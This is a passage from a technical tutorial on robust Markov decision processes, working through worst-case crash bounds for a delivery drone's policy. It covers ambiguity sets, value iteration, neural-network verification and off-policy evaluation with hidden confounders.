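The worst single wind gives 3.45%, so the drone meets its 5% limit in any one wind. It exceeds the limit, as in the last row, only if the wind can differ from state to state. The worst single wind lies between still air and strong gusts, so a tester who tried only those two extremes would miss it.

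The link between the states matters here because the wind that is worst for one state is mild for the other. If gusts made both icing and crashes more likely, a single strong wind would give d = 0.18 and q = 0.20, and 5.37% would be the correct worst case. A shared cause can therefore rule out the worst combination of errors or make it likely, depending on whether it makes both errors worse at the same time.

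### Kinds of rectangularity

In an **sa-rectangular** set, the errors in each state-action pair's row are independent of those in other rows. In an **s-rectangular** set, errors for different actions in the same state can depend on one another, but errors in different states must be independent. Both kinds of set give the same bound for a policy that takes the same action whenever it visits a given state, because that policy uses only one row per state.

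An s-rectangular set and the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it can give different worst-case returns for a policy that randomises. In Grand-Clément's example, exactly one of two actions leads to the good state, and an s-rectangular set can express this constraint. Tossing a coin at every visit then guarantees a return of 2.37. The sa-rectangular set also contains a model in which neither action leads to the good state, so the guarantee falls to zero.

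Every set has a rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the wind, the extension pairs the Cruise row from any wind with the Degraded row from any other, so it includes the 5.37% model.

An **r-rectangular** set builds every row from r shared factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ(s′).

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states and can vary within its own set, independently of the other factors. The weights u are known and fixed. For a drone, one factor might describe what happens in clear air and another what happens in cloud. The weights would then give, for each state, the share of flying time spent in each condition. If the cloud factor gets worse, it gets worse in every state that uses it.

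In a **k-rectangular** set, the rows in some of the states can restrict the rows in the other states to one of at most k different sets of possibilities. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because errors in one state never restrict those in another. The best-known example with a larger k is "lightning does not strike twice", which lets the rows depart from the nominal model at most K times along a trajectory. It has k = K + 1, because only the number of departures still available matters, and that number ranges from 0 to K.

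For the drone, let each departure double d or q for one step. With one departure available in Cruise, the adversary can use it at once, for a crash probability of 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.1186 = 3.13%, or save it for Degraded, which gives only 2.95%. Repeating this comparison for larger budgets gives:

| Departures allowed per trip | Worst crash probability from Cruise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07% |
| 1 | 3.13% |
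| 2 | 4.90% |
| 3 | 5.05% |
| No limit | 5.37% |

The drone fails only if three or more bad steps on one trip are plausible, which an engineer may find easier to judge than a distance between distributions. Grand-Clément criticises these models for assuming that the decision maker can see how the transition probabilities departed from the nominal ones, when in practice only the resulting states are visible. This is a serious problem for planning, because the optimal policy may rely on the count of bad steps, but it does not affect the evaluation of a fixed policy that ignores the count. Grand-Clément also notes that k can be very large for some sets, and that it is unclear how to extend the general k-rectangular model to problems without a fixed horizon.

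### Why linked errors are hard to evaluate

With a rectangular set, the tester can find the worst case by a recursion that picks the worst row for each state separately. This works because a rectangular set always contains a model made up of those rows. The wind set contains no such model. More generally, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that if a set is compact and contains every mixture of its members, the recursion gives the correct worst case for all policies and all rewards only when the set is rectangular.

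Other methods might still work, but for some linked sets the evaluation is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's notes show this with a traveller moving between n towns along one-way roads. There is only one action, so the policy makes no choices. The ambiguity set contains every model that uses only the existing roads and in which the probabilities out of each town sum to 1, as do the probabilities into it. The condition on incoming probabilities links the rows.

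The traveller starts at home and earns 1 for each period spent there, so the worst model keeps the traveller away longest. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average time between visits home to n steps. With discounting, irregular visits give a higher return than regular ones with the same average gap. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that value only if the traveller comes home exactly every n steps. That requires a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a map allows such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is at least as hard.

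This result applies to the hardest sets, but many linked sets are easy to test. The wind set has only one unknown, the wind strength, so the tester can quickly evaluate the drone at a thousand values. With many shared parameters, a grid becomes too large to evaluate, but the tester can still sample parameter values.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found a class of linked sets that the known hardness proof does not cover. Each set is a ball around the whole transition model, with a single error budget β shared by all the rows. The proof does not apply to these balls because it requires a set with many separate linear constraints.

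Their method first divides the budget among the rows. Once each row has its own radius, the set is sa-rectangular, and the original ball is the union of the sets for all possible divisions. In each of them, the worst model moves every row in the same direction k, by an amount b that differs from row to row. The worst-case return is then

J − γ max over b and k of (k·v)(f·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b),

where J is the nominal return, v lists the nominal value of each state, and f measures how often the policy visits each state. The term v_b is the value function the policy would have if the amounts b were its rewards. The product k·v is the value lost per unit of shift, and f·b is larger when the adversary spends its budget on rows that the policy uses often.

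The formula uses only quantities from the nominal model, and algorithms based on it did much better than brute-force search in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. But it still requires maximising over b and k, a type of problem that Kumar and colleagues call only "potentially tractable". They also assume a radius small enough that no model in the ball has a negative probability. The drone's smallest entry is 0.01, which limits the radius of an ordinary Euclidean ball (p = 2) to about 0.012. This is a real restriction because safety tests usually involve such small entries.

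Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, treat linked sets more generally. They propose a randomised search that finds the true worst case but is inefficient, and a faster method whose error depends on how far the set is from rectangular. If a tester stops a search early, the result can show only that the policy fails, not that it passes.

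### What shared factors change

Shared factors seemed able to link states and keep the computation fast. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) tested them in *Robust Markov Decision Process* on a machine-replacement problem with ten states. Eight states describe a machine's wear and two describe repairs, and in each state the operator either repairs the machine or does nothing. The reward per period is 20 in the first seven states of wear, 0 in the eighth, 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one. The discount factor is 0.8, and the machine is equally likely to start in any state.

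They took the nominal model's optimal policy, scaled its nominal return to 100, and computed its worst-case return over two sets. To build the factor set, they approximated the 20 nominal rows as mixtures of 12 factors and let the factors vary. To build the s-rectangular set, they let the rows vary directly. In both sets, no single probability could change by more than τ.

| τ | Worst case, shared factors | Worst case, s-rectangular |
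|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.40 | 91.74 |
| 0.07 | 92.21 | 88.56 |
| 0.09 | 90.04 | 85.46 |

Goyal and Grand-Clément concluded that the shared-factor model is less conservative. The numbers support this for these two sets, but the links between states cannot be the reason. Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that when rewards do not depend on the next state, as in this problem, a compact r-rectangular set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension. Removing every link from the factor set would therefore have left the middle column unchanged.

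The gap must therefore come from how much individual rows can change. Goyal and Grand-Clement also limited the sum of the absolute changes, to √10 τ for each factor and, in the s-rectangular set, to √20 τ for the two rows of each state combined. A row in the factor set is a mixture of factors, so its total change is also at most √10 τ, or about 3.2τ. In the s-rectangular set, the adversary can apply the full √20 τ, or about 4.5τ, to the row for the action the policy takes.

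Factors make no difference in this case because the same version of a factor is worst for every state that uses it. A factor is a distribution over next states, and its worst version puts the most probability on the least valuable of them. The same reasoning applies to crash probabilities, where the worst version puts the most probability on the next states most likely to lead to a crash. The wind set behaves differently because the wind changes each state's row in its own way, and no set of shared factors with fixed weights can represent it.

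If rewards do depend on the next state, the same next state can bring a low reward from one state and a high reward from another. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 prove that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and credit the proof to OpenAI's ChatGPT. With one factor, the next state has the same distribution p from every state, so after the first step any two successive states are independent draws from p. In the proof, each state represents a person, and the reward is 0 when two successive people know each other and 1 when they do not. The worst p makes it as likely as possible that they know each other. The resulting return determines the size of the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else, which is itself NP-hard to find.

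Shared factors do not make evaluation tractable in general. Goyal and Grand-Clement's original algorithm is still valid in their model, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. A tester whose measure has that form can compute the bound quickly, but a rectangular set would give the same number.

### Models that stay fixed and models that change

So far we have assumed that the wind stays constant for the whole trip. If it can change at every step, the same trip can have still air while the drone cruises and gusts while it is degraded, and the worst case is 5.37% again. The tester therefore has to compare how long a hidden cause lasts with how long a trip lasts. For a 20-minute delivery in weather that changes over several hours, 3.45% is the relevant figure.

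Grand-Clément proves a general version of this. If the model can change at each step in response to the current state, the worst case for a memoryless policy equals the worst case over the rectangular extension, so links between states have no effect on it.

Even a model that changes without regard to the current state can reduce the return more than a fixed one. In Grand-Clément's example, a system has two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model sends it to the first state from either state, another sends it to the second, and the set contains all mixtures of the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst fixed mixture gives a return of 4.99. A model that alternates between the two extremes can make the system switch states at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

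For rectangular sets and memoryless policies, the worst-case bound is the same whether the transition model is fixed or changes over time. Each time the system returns to a state, the adversary faces the same choice with the same future, so a row that was worst before is still worst. A rectangular bound therefore holds even if the real transition probabilities change from step to step, as long as they stay inside the set.

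The equality can fail for policies with memory. In the example with two actions, the policy that learns from its first try guarantees 4.29 only if the model is fixed. If the model can change, the remembered action can fail at every later visit, and the guarantee falls to 0.45. The policy that tosses a coin every time still guarantees 2.37. If the model can change, a test against fixed models can therefore overstate the guarantee of a learned policy that adapts during use, because what the policy learns may not stay true. A tester can make such a policy memoryless by including its memory in the state. A rectangular set over these larger states lets the model depend on what the policy remembers, so the bound is valid but may be lower than the true worst case over fixed models.

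### What the extra caution costs

Kumar and colleagues argue that rectangular sets are far too cautious. A ball that limits total error excludes models in which every row has its largest possible error, but the smallest rectangular set containing the ball includes them. The ball fills an exponentially smaller share of that set as states are added. For comparison, an ordinary ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it.

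The volume of the set is a poor guide to the size of the bound, because the bound depends only on the worst model in the set. For the drone, suppose d can rise by a fraction a and q by a fraction b, with a² + b² ≤ 1. Either number can still double, but not both at once. The worst crash probability is then about 4.2%, compared with 5.37% when both can double, and the drone passes. This rounded set is reasonable if the errors come from separate small samples, which are unlikely to both be badly wrong in the same direction, but not if one storm could cause both errors.

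The main defence of rectangular sets is that their bounds are still valid. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the worst value over the rectangular extension is never better than the worst value over the original set, so a policy that passes the rectangular test also passes the linked test, and the tester can stop there. If the policy fails, the tester can check whether any single cause could produce the worst-case model. For the drone, that model requires two different winds, so the tester next searches over single winds.

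A loose bound does more harm when engineers use it to choose a policy. Goyal and Grand-Clement computed the policy with the best worst case over their s-rectangular set. At τ = 0.09, this policy raised the worst-case return from 85.46 to 86.62 but lowered the nominal return from 100 to 97.81. Over 10,000 random models within the same limit on individual entries, it averaged 95.79 and the ordinary policy averaged 97.55, so it lost more on average than it gained in the worst case.

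Linking errors carries the opposite risk. The 3.45% bound holds only if still air and gusts never occur on the same trip. If fog can persist in a sheltered valley while gusts blow over the ridge above it, the linked set omits a real danger and the drone passes a test it should fail. A tester who uses a link to turn a failure into a pass therefore needs evidence for the link, such as flight records showing that icing and gusts do not occur on the same trips.

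## Computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy

A bound over a rectangular set also holds for any linked set inside it, and the tester can compute the bound one state at a time. In the drone example, each state gets a total variation radius of 0.02, which 6,850 visits per state supported at 95% confidence. The crash probability is 2.07% under the nominal model and 4.43% under the worst model in this set.

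### The recursion

Once the policy is fixed, each state s has one nominal row and a set 𝒫ₛ of allowed rows around it. Grand-Clément treats evaluation as an ordinary MDP in which an imagined adversary makes the decisions. The adversary's possible actions in state s are the rows in 𝒫ₛ, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Choosing a row in every state amounts to choosing one model from the set, which works because the set is rectangular. The worst-case values then satisfy

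v(s) = min over p in 𝒫ₛ of Σ p(s′)[r(s, s′) + γv(s′)],

where r(s, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′. For a crash probability, with v fixed at 1 for Crashed and 0 for Delivered, the equation becomes

v(s) = max over p in 𝒫ₛ of Σ p(s′)v(s′).

The worst rows and the values depend on each other, so the tester starts by guessing the values, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side for every state and uses the results as the next guess. One pass through all the states is called a sweep.

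With discounting, repeated sweeps converge to the true worst-case values from any starting guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most δ in every state. Under any single row, the discounted averages on the right-hand side differ by at most γδ. The smallest of many averages cannot change by more than the averages do, so the updated guesses also differ by at most γδ. A sweep leaves the true worst-case values unchanged, so each sweep multiplies the error by γ or less. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and about 690 when γ is 0.99.

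A crash probability has no discount factor, but the error still shrinks over repeated sweeps because the drone's trips end. In every model in the set, the drone has less than a 12% chance of still flying after two more steps, so every two sweeps shrink the error by a factor of more than eight.

The equations can have more than one solution if some model lets the system run forever. For example, if the drone could hover indefinitely, the equation for the hovering state would be v = v, which any number solves. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers often rule out such problems by requiring every model in the set to have the same possible transitions. The drone's set doesn't meet this condition, because in some of its models Cruise never leads directly to a crash. The bound is still correct because every trip ends in every model.

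### The worst row under total variation

To find the worst row in a total variation set, the tester only needs to sort the next states by their current crash probability. The tester then moves an amount of probability equal to the radius from the best state to the worst. If the best state has less than that amount, the tester takes the rest from the next best. If the radius is an L1 distance, the tester moves half of it.

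From Cruise, the best next state is Delivered and the worst is Crashed, so the row 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 becomes 0.88, 0.09, 0.03. From Degraded, the only alternative to a crash is returning to Cruise, so 0.90, 0.10 becomes 0.88, 0.12. The two equations are then

x = 0.03 + 0.09y

y = 0.12 + 0.88x

and x = 0.0408/0.9208, or 4.43%. The figure from Degraded is 15.9%. The drone meets its 5% limit in every model in the set.

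Repeated sweeps reach the same answer. The table shows the crash probability from Cruise when both unknown values start at 0 and when both start at 1.

| Sweeps | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 12.00% |
| 3 | 4.32% | 5.03% |
| 5 | 4.42% | 4.48% |
| 7 | 4.43% | 4.43% |

The starting point matters if the tester stops early. If the iteration starts from 0, every intermediate figure is too low, so a tester who stopped after one sweep would report a worst case of 3% when the true figure is 4.43%. Starting from 1 makes every intermediate figure a valid upper bound, and five sweeps are enough to show that the drone passes. The gap between the two runs shows how much error could remain. Suilen and colleagues list several versions of value iteration designed to control this error, including interval iteration.

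A reader can check a reported bound with one sweep instead of repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a supplier claims that the crash probability is at most 4.5% from Cruise and 16% from Degraded. One sweep from those figures gives 0.03 + 0.09 × 0.16 = 4.44% and 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.045 = 15.96%. Neither result exceeds the claimed figure, so the claim holds for every model in the set. This works because a larger guess never produces a smaller update. Sweeps that start from 0 begin below the claimed figures, so they never rise above them, and they converge to the true worst case. The check requires only the set and the claimed values.

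### Reading off the worst-case model

The rows that attain the maximum at the final values form a worst-case model. For the drone, these are the two altered rows above. Grand-Clément proves that a single model can be worst from every starting state, so the tester does not need a separate search for each one.

The model shows where the bound comes from. If only the Cruise row were wrong, the crash probability would be 4.24%, and if only the Degraded row were wrong, it would be 2.26%. Almost all the increase therefore comes from tripling the small chance of crashing directly from Cruise. An operator who wants a tighter bound should first look for evidence about those crashes, even though Degraded looks like the more dangerous state. Engineers can also run the model in a simulator.

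A transition model extracted before the values converge may not be the worst case. Grand-Clément shows that if the computed values are within ε of the true ones, the policy's return in the extracted model is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the worst case. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this bound allows a gap of almost 0.2. The tester should therefore evaluate the policy in the extracted model, which only requires solving a system of linear equations.

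Policy iteration here improves the adversary's policy. It finds the worst row in each state for the current values, solves the resulting model exactly, and repeats until the rows stop changing. If the tester starts from the drone's nominal values of 2.07% and 11.9%, the first round picks the two altered rows and gives 4.43%. The ranking of the next states has not changed, so the method stops. Suilen and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers seem to prefer policy iteration for robust problems because it solves fewer inner problems, but they knew of no extensive experiments confirming this advantage.

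### Intervals and Kullback–Leibler sets

Only the inner step changes when the set has a different shape. If the set bounds each transition probability with an interval, the tester first assigns each next state its lower limit. The tester then adds as much of the remaining probability to the worst next state as its upper limit allows, then to the second worst, and so on until none remains.

With 6,850 visits and the Wilson limits described earlier, the lower limits from Cruise are 0.890 for delivery, 0.081 for Degraded and 0.007 for a crash, leaving 0.021 of probability to assign. The worst case adds 0.006 of this to a crash, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.014, and the remaining 0.015 to Degraded. Delivery stays at its lower limit.

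Kullback–Leibler sets require a search over one number. The adversary wants the row with the highest average crash probability within a divergence of r. Putting a price λ on each unit of divergence turns the limit into a cost, and the best row for a given price then has a simple form:

p(s′) is proportional to p̂(s′) exp(v(s′)/λ).

Substituting this row back in gives the worst average as

min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log Σ p̂(s′) exp(v(s′)/λ) }.

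The original problem has one unknown for each next state, but this dual problem has only one, λ. Every λ gives a valid upper bound, so a careless search makes the bound looser but not wrong. For the drone in Cruise, with r = 0.00054, the best λ is about 3.5. The formula then multiplies the crash probability by 1.33 and the probability of Degraded by 1.04, and rescales the row to sum to 1. With λ = 1, the same step would give a bound of 3.0% instead of 2.56%.

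The next table compares the three sets, all built from 6,850 visits to each state and intended to give 95% confidence. For simplicity, the Kullback–Leibler set uses the Cruise radius in both states.

| Set | Worst row from Cruise (Delivered, Degraded, Crashed) | Worst row from Degraded (Cruise, Crashed) | Crash bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.900, 0.100 | 2.07% |
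| Total variation | 0.880, 0.090, 0.030 | 0.880, 0.120 | 4.43% |
| Intervals | 0.890, 0.096, 0.014 | 0.890, 0.110 | 2.65% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.894, 0.093, 0.013 | 0.890, 0.110 | 2.56% |

The shape of the set therefore accounts for most of the difference between 4.43% and the nominal figure. The two lower bounds rely on large-sample approximations, which should be good here because the data include about 69 crashes from Cruise and 685 from Degraded.

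### Running cost and tools

In a crash probability calculation, all rows use the same values, so the states need to be ranked only once per sweep. A robust sweep over total variation or interval sets then takes little more computation than an ordinary one, which multiplies each transition probability by a value and adds up the results. A model with 100 states has at most 10,000 transitions, so a computer can run thousands of sweeps in well under a second.

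Planning takes more computation than evaluating a fixed policy because every update must also choose among actions. It is harder still when a set limits the total error across all the actions in a state, since the adversary can divide that allowance among them. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, solve this problem by computing how much of the allowance the adversary would need to lower each action's value to a given level. If these amounts add up to no more than the allowance, the adversary can reach that level, and the algorithm tries a lower one. With S states and A actions, an ordinary update takes time proportional to AS². Their algorithm adds a logarithmic factor for Kullback–Leibler and weighted L1 sets, while general-purpose solvers take time proportional to about A³S³.

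On artificial problems with 100 states, 100 actions and an L1 set, the new method took 104 seconds on one processor thread, while the commercial solver CPLEX took 16,941 seconds (4.7 hours) and two other commercial solvers took about nine hours each. Its advantage over earlier specialised methods is less consistent. An older algorithm, the homotopy method, took 4,241 seconds on the same problems but only 31 seconds on a standard taxi-routing benchmark, where the new method took 560. All of these times are for finding a policy, and testing a fixed one takes less time. They are still relevant to a tester who wants the best attainable worst case as a benchmark.

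Existing software mostly supports intervals. A model checker takes a description of a system and a property, such as "the drone eventually crashes", and computes the probability that the property holds. According to the 2024 survey by Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both handle basic interval MDPs, and PRISM has slightly better support for writing the models. A newer package, IntervalMDP.jl, handles interval MDPs in Julia.

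A tester can also use these tools for a total variation set by giving each entry the interval from p̂ − r to p̂ + r, cut off at 0 and 1. With at most three possible next states, the intervals describe the same set, so an interval tool gives the drone's 4.43%. With four or more, the intervals allow additional rows, so the bound is still valid but may be looser. Suilen and colleagues' definition of an interval MDP also requires every possible transition to have a lower limit above zero. The drone's crash entry from Cruise has a lower limit of 0. The tester can replace this with a tiny positive number without changing the bound, because the worst case uses the upper limit.

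### Continuous states without a table

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can have a row for every state. One option is to estimate the worst-case value from simulated transitions, using the method in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The method assumes the tester has a finite list of generating models, such as simulators for still air, light wind and gusts. In each state, the adversary chooses a weight for each model, and the next state is drawn from the weighted mixture. The tester must be able to sample from the generating models but does not need formulas for their probabilities.

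In each round, the method runs the simulators under the current weights and estimates, for each generating model, the return that would follow if the next transition came from that model. It then shifts weight towards the models with low estimated returns. The program computes the new weights from a formula when it reaches a state, so it never stores weights for all states. The final estimate is an average over the rounds.

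Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate comes within ε of the worst-case value after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples. Earlier methods for continuous states required a small discount factor or a small ambiguity set, and some can diverge without such restrictions.

More samples cannot make the guarantee arbitrarily accurate. The method represents values as weighted sums of chosen state features, and the theorem covers only values of ε at least 8/(1 − γ) times the error of that representation. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 800, so a representation error of 0.01 limits the guarantee to an accuracy of 8, when returns can reach 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. The actual error may be much smaller than this bound.

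The theorem also assumes that the simulated process settles quickly into a stable long-run pattern and that the features vary enough within that pattern. These assumptions suit a system that runs continuously, but a drone trip stays in Delivered or Crashed once it reaches either state, so a tester would probably need to start a new trip each time one ends and adapt the performance measure.

The result does not cover physical effects missing from every generating model, because mixing the models cannot add them. The weights can differ from state to state, so the set includes the combination of still air in Cruise and gusts in Degraded that gave 5.37% earlier.

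### Bringing in a neural network

The recursion uses only the row that the policy produces in each state. On a finite model, the tester can therefore run the network once in each state, record its action and look up the row for that action. If the network outputs a probability for each action, the tester averages the rows, using those probabilities as weights. The size of the network affects only this first step.

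The table is reliable only if the network always acts the same way within a state. Suppose the drone's Degraded state covers every level of damage h from 0 to 1, and the network reads h from a sensor. Below 0.5, the drone flies on, with a crash probability of 0.075 + 0.10h. At 0.5 and above, it slows down, with a crash probability of 0.025 + 0.10h. If all levels of damage are equally likely, the average crash probability is 10%, as in the nominal table.

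A tester can divide the range of h into regions and use a neural network verifier, such as the step-wise tools described at the start, to find every action that the network might choose in each region. The tester then bounds the transition probabilities over all states and possible actions in the region. The result is an interval MDP with one state per region, in which the adversary chooses both the action and the probabilities. The policy is still fixed, but the model no longer specifies exactly which action the policy takes at each point.

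Treating all of Degraded as one region gives a crash probability of up to 17.5%, because the model can combine the heaviest damage with flying on. The network never does this. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the false combination and lowers the maximum to 12.5%. Finer regions bring each region's maximum closer to its average. With the radius of 0.02 added as before, the bounds from Cruise are:

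| Regions for damage | Crash bound from Cruise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13% |
| 2 | 4.66% |
| 10 | 4.48% |
| Limit as regions shrink | 4.43% |

The drone fails with one region and passes with two, although the policy and the world are the same in both cases. The extra 0.70 percentage points in the first row come entirely from the grouping. A finer grid would remove them, but more flight data would not.

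Bacci and Parker combined these steps for learned policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which treats networks that choose actions at random. Their intervals cover the action probabilities that a network may output within a region, and a model checker then bounds the probability of failure. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz and colleagues applied a related method to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They used a verifier to find the possible advisories in each region and computed the collision risk for the worst of them. They took the probabilities of aircraft motion as given, so their guarantees allow for imprecise knowledge of the network's behaviour but not for a wrong model of the aircraft. To cover both, a tester must widen the intervals further to allow for errors in the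 model.

Grouping cannot make a bound too low if the verifier and the transition bounds are sound, so a pass on a coarse grid is valid. A failure may come from the grouping itself. The tester can check whether the worst-case model relies on an action that the network never takes at that point, as it did when it relied on flying on with heavy damage. If so, splitting that region is likely to help more than refining the whole grid. If the bound stays above the limit as the regions shrink, the cause is probably the policy or the ambiguity set.

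The number of variables soon limits this approach. A drone described by three coordinates of position and three of velocity needs a million regions if each variable has ten intervals, and 64 million if each has twenty. Adding battery charge at ten levels multiplies either number by ten. Each region needs at least one run of the verifier, which takes much longer than running the network once. Wider regions reduce the count, but their looseness can build up over a long trip because each step starts with the uncertainty left by the last. For a policy that acts on camera images, dividing up the space of all possible images is impossible in practice, so the tester needs either a much simpler description of what the camera sees or a method based on samples.

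## Testing when there are only logged data

The computations so far start from a nominal model of what happens when the tested policy is in control. Testers usually get that model by flying the policy or running it in a simulator. If they can do neither, they may have only records made under a different policy, such as a hospital's treatment records or logs of drone flights by human pilots. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new policy would perform.

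### Estimating a new policy from old records

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) describes three standard methods. The direct method fits a model to the records and evaluates the new policy in that model. Importance sampling keeps the recorded outcomes but weights each trip by how many times likelier the new policy is than the old one to choose the recorded actions. Suppose that pilots in the Degraded state fly on half the time and slow down otherwise, while the new policy always flies on. A trip on which the pilots flew on once gets a weight of 2, one on which they did so twice gets 4, and any trip on which they slowed down gets 0. The weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so a few trips may dominate the estimate. Doubly robust methods start from the direct estimate and use the weights to correct its errors. They remain unbiased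 if either the model or the weights are accurate.

The records have to include the actions the new policy would take. All three methods also assume that the environment will respond in deployment as it did in the records. The weights correct for a change of policy but not for changed conditions such as a colder winter or a heavier payload.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The estimates can also be wrong when the world has not changed. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also raises the patient's risk of death. If the records omit the heart failure, late treatment looks more harmful than it is. Statisticians call an unrecorded common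 cause of actions and outcomes a hidden confounder.

The drone's pilots might hear from the rotor how bad the damage is, which the log does not record.

| Damage | Share of visits to Degraded | How often pilots fly on | Crash probability if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 90% | 8% |
| Severe | 50% | 10% | 28% |

Among the recorded visits in which pilots flew on, 90% involved light damage, so the log gives a crash probability of 10%, as in the nominal model. The new policy does not observe the rotor sound and flies on every time, so its true crash probability from Degraded is 18%. This makes the crash probability for a whole trip from Cruise 2.83% instead of 2.07%. The correct importance weights would be 1.11 for light damage and 10 for severe damage, but the log does not show how severe the damage was on each visit, and the ordinary method gives every visit a weight of 2.

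Namkoong and colleagues note that off-policy evaluation is impossible if hidden factors can have unlimited influence. They therefore assume that a hidden factor can multiply the odds of choosing an action by at most Γ. If such factors affect every decision, the errors multiply, so when each decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the weight of a trip with ten decisions can be wrong by a factor of 6.2.

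The bounds are much tighter if hidden causes affect only one decision. In a sepsis example, Namkoong and colleagues compared two policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics on arrival, and assumed that doctors' later decisions followed protocols based on recorded measurements. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these bounds could still distinguish the policies with Γ above 5, while bounds that allowed hidden causes at every decision became uninformative near Γ = 1.5.

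### Limiting how far the probabilities can shift

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, cover both hidden causes and a changed environment with a single limit, Λ. Let P be the next-state probabilities in the records and U those that the new policy will face. The ambiguity set contains every U for which

1/Λ ≤ U(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ≤ Λ.

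With Λ = 1, this is ordinary off-policy evaluation. In the rotor example, the ratio is 0.18/0.10 = 1.8 for a crash and 0.82/0.90 = 0.91 for a return to Cruise, so any Λ of at least 1.8 covers the hidden damage. If hidden damage multiplies a probability by up to 1.8 and a harsher climate by up to a further 1.3, Λ must be about 2.3 to cover both. No value of Λ can add an outcome that has zero probability in the records.

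The set is sa-rectangular, so the usual recursion applies, and the worst row has a simple form. For returns, the worst average value of the next state is

(1/Λ) × the ordinary mean + (1 − 1/Λ) × the mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes.

With Λ = 2, the worst-case value is half the ordinary mean plus half the mean of the worst third of outcomes. If three next states are equally likely and have values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the mean of the worst third is 0.2, so the worst-case value is 0.35. The adversary produces this value by doubling the probability of the worst state to 2/3 and halving the probabilities of the other two to 1/6 each.

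For the drone, high crash probabilities are the bad outcomes. The worst third from Degraded contains all the crashes, with probability 0.10, and 0.233 of the probability of returning to Cruise. The formula raises the crash probability to 0.20 and lowers the probability of Cruise to 0.80. From Cruise, it doubles both bad outcomes, giving

x = 0.02 + 0.18y

y = 0.20 + 0.80x

and x = 0.056/0.856, or 6.54%. The drone fails its 5% limit.

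| Λ | Crash bound from Cruise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07% |
| 1.5 | 3.98% |
| 2 | 6.54% |
| 4 | 23.5% |

Bennett and colleagues let Λ differ between state-action pairs. If the tester has good reason to trust the Cruise row and suspects hidden causes only in Degraded, setting Λ to 1 for Cruise and 2 for Degraded gives 3.02%, and the drone passes.

The method assumes that hidden factors take independent values at each step. A crack in a rotor violates this assumption because it persists from one step to the next. Bennett and colleagues cite a result from Namkoong and colleagues showing that hidden factors that depend on their past values can change a policy's value by an amount exponential in the number of steps.

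Bennett and colleagues call their bounds "sharp", meaning that no tighter bounds are possible from the recorded transition probabilities and Λ without further assumptions. An earlier method, which limited how much hidden factors could influence the choice of action, did not give sharp bounds when there were more than two actions. A sharp bound can still be far from the policy's real performance, because the real world may not be the worst one in the set.

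### Estimating the bound

For a small table of states, the tester can apply the formula to the estimated rows. In a continuous state space, most recorded states occur only once, so Bennett and colleagues estimate three functions from the records:

- the worst-case value of each state and action
- the threshold that separates the worst tail of next states from the rest
- the visit ratio, which compares how often the policy would visit each state in the worst-case model with how often the state appears in the records.

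Their estimator takes the estimated value at the start and adds a correction, which is the average of the value function's errors on the recorded transitions, weighted by the visit ratios. Errors in the three functions affect the result only through their products and squares. Errors of about 0.1 in the functions would therefore shift the result by something like 0.01, which is comparable to ordinary sampling error with 10,000 transitions. For large samples, the tester can subtract 1.64 standard errors from the estimate to get a 95% lower bound on the worst-case return.

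Some mistakes in these functions make the bound looser but not wrong. The mean of the worst tail is the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

b + (1 + Λ) × E[min(0, v − b)],

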